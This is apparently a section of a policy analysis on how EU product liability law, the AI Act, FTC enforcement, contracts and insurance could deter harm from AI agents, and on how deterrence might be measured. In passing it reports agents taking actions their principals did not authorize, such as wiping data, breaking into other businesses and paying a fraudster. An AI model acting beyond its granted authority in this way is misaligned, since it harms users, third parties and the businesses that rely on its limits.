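The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the producer strictly liable to certain victims if a defect causes harm. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

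Victims of AI agents will often lack the evidence to prove a defect, because the developer or deployer has the logs. The directive helps them in two main ways. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court also presumes a defect, unless the defendant proves otherwise, if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
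- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

A court can also presume a defect or its role in the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

The first presumption discourages a company from hiding its logs but may not encourage it to keep any, because the duty covers only evidence the company has. The second can encourage it to keep them if another law requires the product to keep logs.

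The directive will not help most of the victims described so far, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or loss of data they do not use professionally. Someone whose AI assistant wipes the family photographs might have a claim. PocketOS and the manufacturer that paid €48,000 to a criminal would have to rely on negligence law or a contract, as would the manufacturer's suppliers if they are companies.

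The EU's AI Act comes closest to directly requiring two of the four controls. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, must log events automatically. Deployers must keep those logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must also design systems so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Testers approved dangerous commands often enough to justify that concern, but awareness is a weak remedy. An agent that pays invoices is not on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to a manufacturer that ran one. Most of the duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028.

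### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new law because it already enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, usually without having to prove intent. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid responsibility for what they caused. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes the comparison: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool.

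Comparing an agent to a tool works best when the agent does as instructed. In an authorization failure, the agent does something its principal did not want, and the comparison does not establish who should have prevented it. The appeals court also called Perplexity's assistant a tool, and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. Ferguson used the same word to argue that companies should be held responsible. Calling an agent a tool rules out blaming the agent, but courts must still choose among the developer, the deployer and the user.

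Ferguson was more lenient two years earlier, when he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that the law requires substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that it was wrong to punish a developer because customers might misuse a general tool. The agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. The two positions are compatible, because the recent cases involve actual break-ins by the companies' own agents. Even so, a company planning several years ahead can't be sure how strictly the next chair will apply such a broad law, which makes the penalty less certain and probably weakens deterrence.

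CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency had subpoenaed both companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the demands went out on 14 October, run to more than 50 pages each, and ask about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The source also said that the agency plans to make senior executives testify.

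The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. That would be easier to prove than consumer injury from agents breaking into another business. It would also give some force to voluntary promises, such as the safety commitments leading developers made at the White House in late September. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to hold them to those commitments. Under this approach, a company can be punished for promising an approval step and not using it, but not for lacking one it never promised. If companies are penalized only for breaking promises, cautious lawyers will advise them to make fewer.

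The likely penalty for a first violation is also modest. The FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its practices, and can seek large fines if the company later breaks it. In the pollution studies, fines deterred other mills but warnings had no detectable effect, so an order without a fine may do little to deter companies that were not investigated.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as in effect a federal standard, under which firms will need unalterable logs of who authorized each task, which permissions they granted and what limits applied. These are the right things to record, but one remark at a public event is not a rule, and a firm does not break the law merely by lacking such logs.

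### What outsiders can see

A company can be punished only for incidents that someone outside it learns about. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred because companies may never report many of them. In October, according to Curi, a White House body that Ferguson co-chairs announced that all AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them. The effect of this requirement will depend on what counts as an incident and what happens to companies that don't report them.

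Outside assessors are another source of information. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that the roughly 1,200 on the shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR knew this because OpenAI gave its investigators access, though OpenAI also helped set the limits of the investigation. The value of such a report depends on what the assessor may see, whether the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings, and who decides what becomes public.

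The FTC can choose what to ask a company and demand documents the company would rather not show. But it generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so suppliers and insurers may learn nothing for years. An assessor who sees less but has the right to publish can be more useful to them.

Regulatory investigations and outside assessments can also interfere with each other. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR, an outside assessor, alongside the companies in the investigation. Its inclusion does not mean it did anything wrong, and the FTC may only want its evidence. But if companies expect regulators to obtain assessors' notes, some may let fewer assessors in or show them less. Requiring outside assessment by law would prevent this, because companies could no longer refuse it.

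### Contracts and insurance

Most deployers will never hear from the FTC. Their contracts and insurance policies are more likely to influence how they use agents.

A contract can decide whether the deployer or the developer pays for an agent's mistake, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, warns that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. Many firms may not have agreed any terms. Vogel describes a simulated crisis that EqualAI, a nonprofit, ran with executives who build and use agents. The imaginary company's vendor contracts did not cover who was responsible for an agent's error, and its audit trails lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the agent's actions. The exercise shows which gaps experienced people find plausible, but it does not measure how common they are.

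Insurers have responded to AI partly by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear its own losses, which gives a firm with substantial assets more reason to be careful. It also takes away victims' best chance of being paid when the firm can't afford to compensate them.

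Others sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters that pays if an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Such an audit could link the price of cover to the controls in this section, though the company gains from both the audit and the policy.

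A much older type of policy already deals with the invoice fraud. Many policies that cover payments to impostors require the firm to confirm new bank details by phoning a number it already had. The insurer can enforce this by asking for evidence of the call when a client makes a claim, so it does not need to watch every client. A manufacturer that wants to be covered therefore has a reason to make the call and record it.

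Under this kind of condition, a firm may not realise that its clerks have stopped phoning until the insurer refuses to pay. If the loss falls on suppliers, the refusal also punishes them for the manufacturer's carelessness. Some of these policies cover only payments made by employees who act in good faith on a fraudulent instruction, so they may not cover a payment an agent makes with no human involved. The manufacturer should ask its insurer about this before letting the agent pay anyone.

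### Why insurers struggle to price care

An insurer that wants to charge careful firms less has to know how much their precautions reduce the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that having a clerk check outgoing files lowers the annual chance of a theft from 2% to 0.5%. The chance of going five years without a claim is then 98% with the check (0.995⁵) and 90% without it (0.98⁵). Nearly every firm will have a clean record either way, so the insurer can learn almost nothing from that record about whether a firm uses the check.

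Combining claims data from many clients helps, but slowly. If an insurer covers 100 firms and half of them have the check, it expects 0.25 claims a year from the firms with the check and one from those without. The chance of no claims in a year is 28% (0.995⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰). With 1,000 firms, it expects 2.5 and 10, which is enough to suggest a difference but not to measure it well. By the time it has several years of data, its clients will be using different models.

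Public data are too sparse to fill the gap. Vogel cites a record compiled by the security firm Manifold that lists only 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, so many of last month's incidents have yet to surface.

An insurer would learn more from testing than from waiting for claims. It could plant 20 fake requests for supplier records during the year. A clerk who reads the original emails might approve two of them, while one who relies on the agent's summary might approve 11. The insurer could tell these clerks apart within months and set the premium accordingly, without anyone losing money. It would have to choose the timing and content of the requests itself, because a firm that knew them in advance could prepare.

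### Data that would show deterrence

The number of reported incidents will not show whether any of this works. Forty-two of Manifold's 59 came to light in the four months before the list appeared in late October, or about ten a month, compared with between one and two a month before that. Agents may have become more dangerous, but firms also use more of them, and people started looking harder after the Hugging Face break-in. Let N be the number of tasks agents carry out, λ the rate of unauthorized actions per task, and d the share of those actions that become public. The expected number of reports is

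R = N × λ × d.

Deterrence would lower λ, but the number of reports could still rise. If a new law cut λ by 30% while a reporting duty doubled d and the number of tasks grew by half, reports would more than double (0.7 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.1), and the law would appear to have failed. Reports could also fall after a law that deterred nothing, if companies hid more incidents for fear of being sued.

A convincing study would need to count tasks as well as failures, and to find the failures without relying on firms to report them honestly. For payments, researchers could match bank records against purchase orders and ask suppliers what they received. Security controls detected only 11 of Manifold's 59 incidents, so a study that relied on firms' own alarms would miss too many failures.

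A study of whether these measures work would need a comparison group. For AB 316, researchers could in principle compare deployers in California with similar firms in other states before and after the law took effect in January 2026. This would reveal little about the law's effect on developers, who sell the same models everywhere. Researchers could also compare products released before and after the EU directive's start date, but companies can rush a release to avoid the new rules, much as small American companies may have stayed below a size threshold to avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An insurer could run the best test by offering randomly chosen clients a discount for adding an approval step, then comparing losses between all clients offered the discount, including those who declined it, and clients who weren't offered it.

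Losses are rare, so even a good study would need to be large. If a law lowered the annual chance of a serious loss from 2% to 1.5%, researchers would need to follow about 11,000 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers could measure precautions much sooner. It would be good early evidence if firms facing greater liability began to hold payments to new accounts and their clerks caught more planted invoices than before.

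Three further results would help show that fear of a penalty caused the improvement. First, firms that had never been sued or investigated should improve too, as other paper mills did after a neighbouring mill was fined. Second, the improvement should be larger where investigators are more likely to trace an agent to its deployer. Third, λ should fall among firms that keep using agents for the same work. If total harm fell only because liability led firms to stop using agents, the agents would be no safer, and researchers would have to check whether the clerks who took back the work made fewer mistakes.
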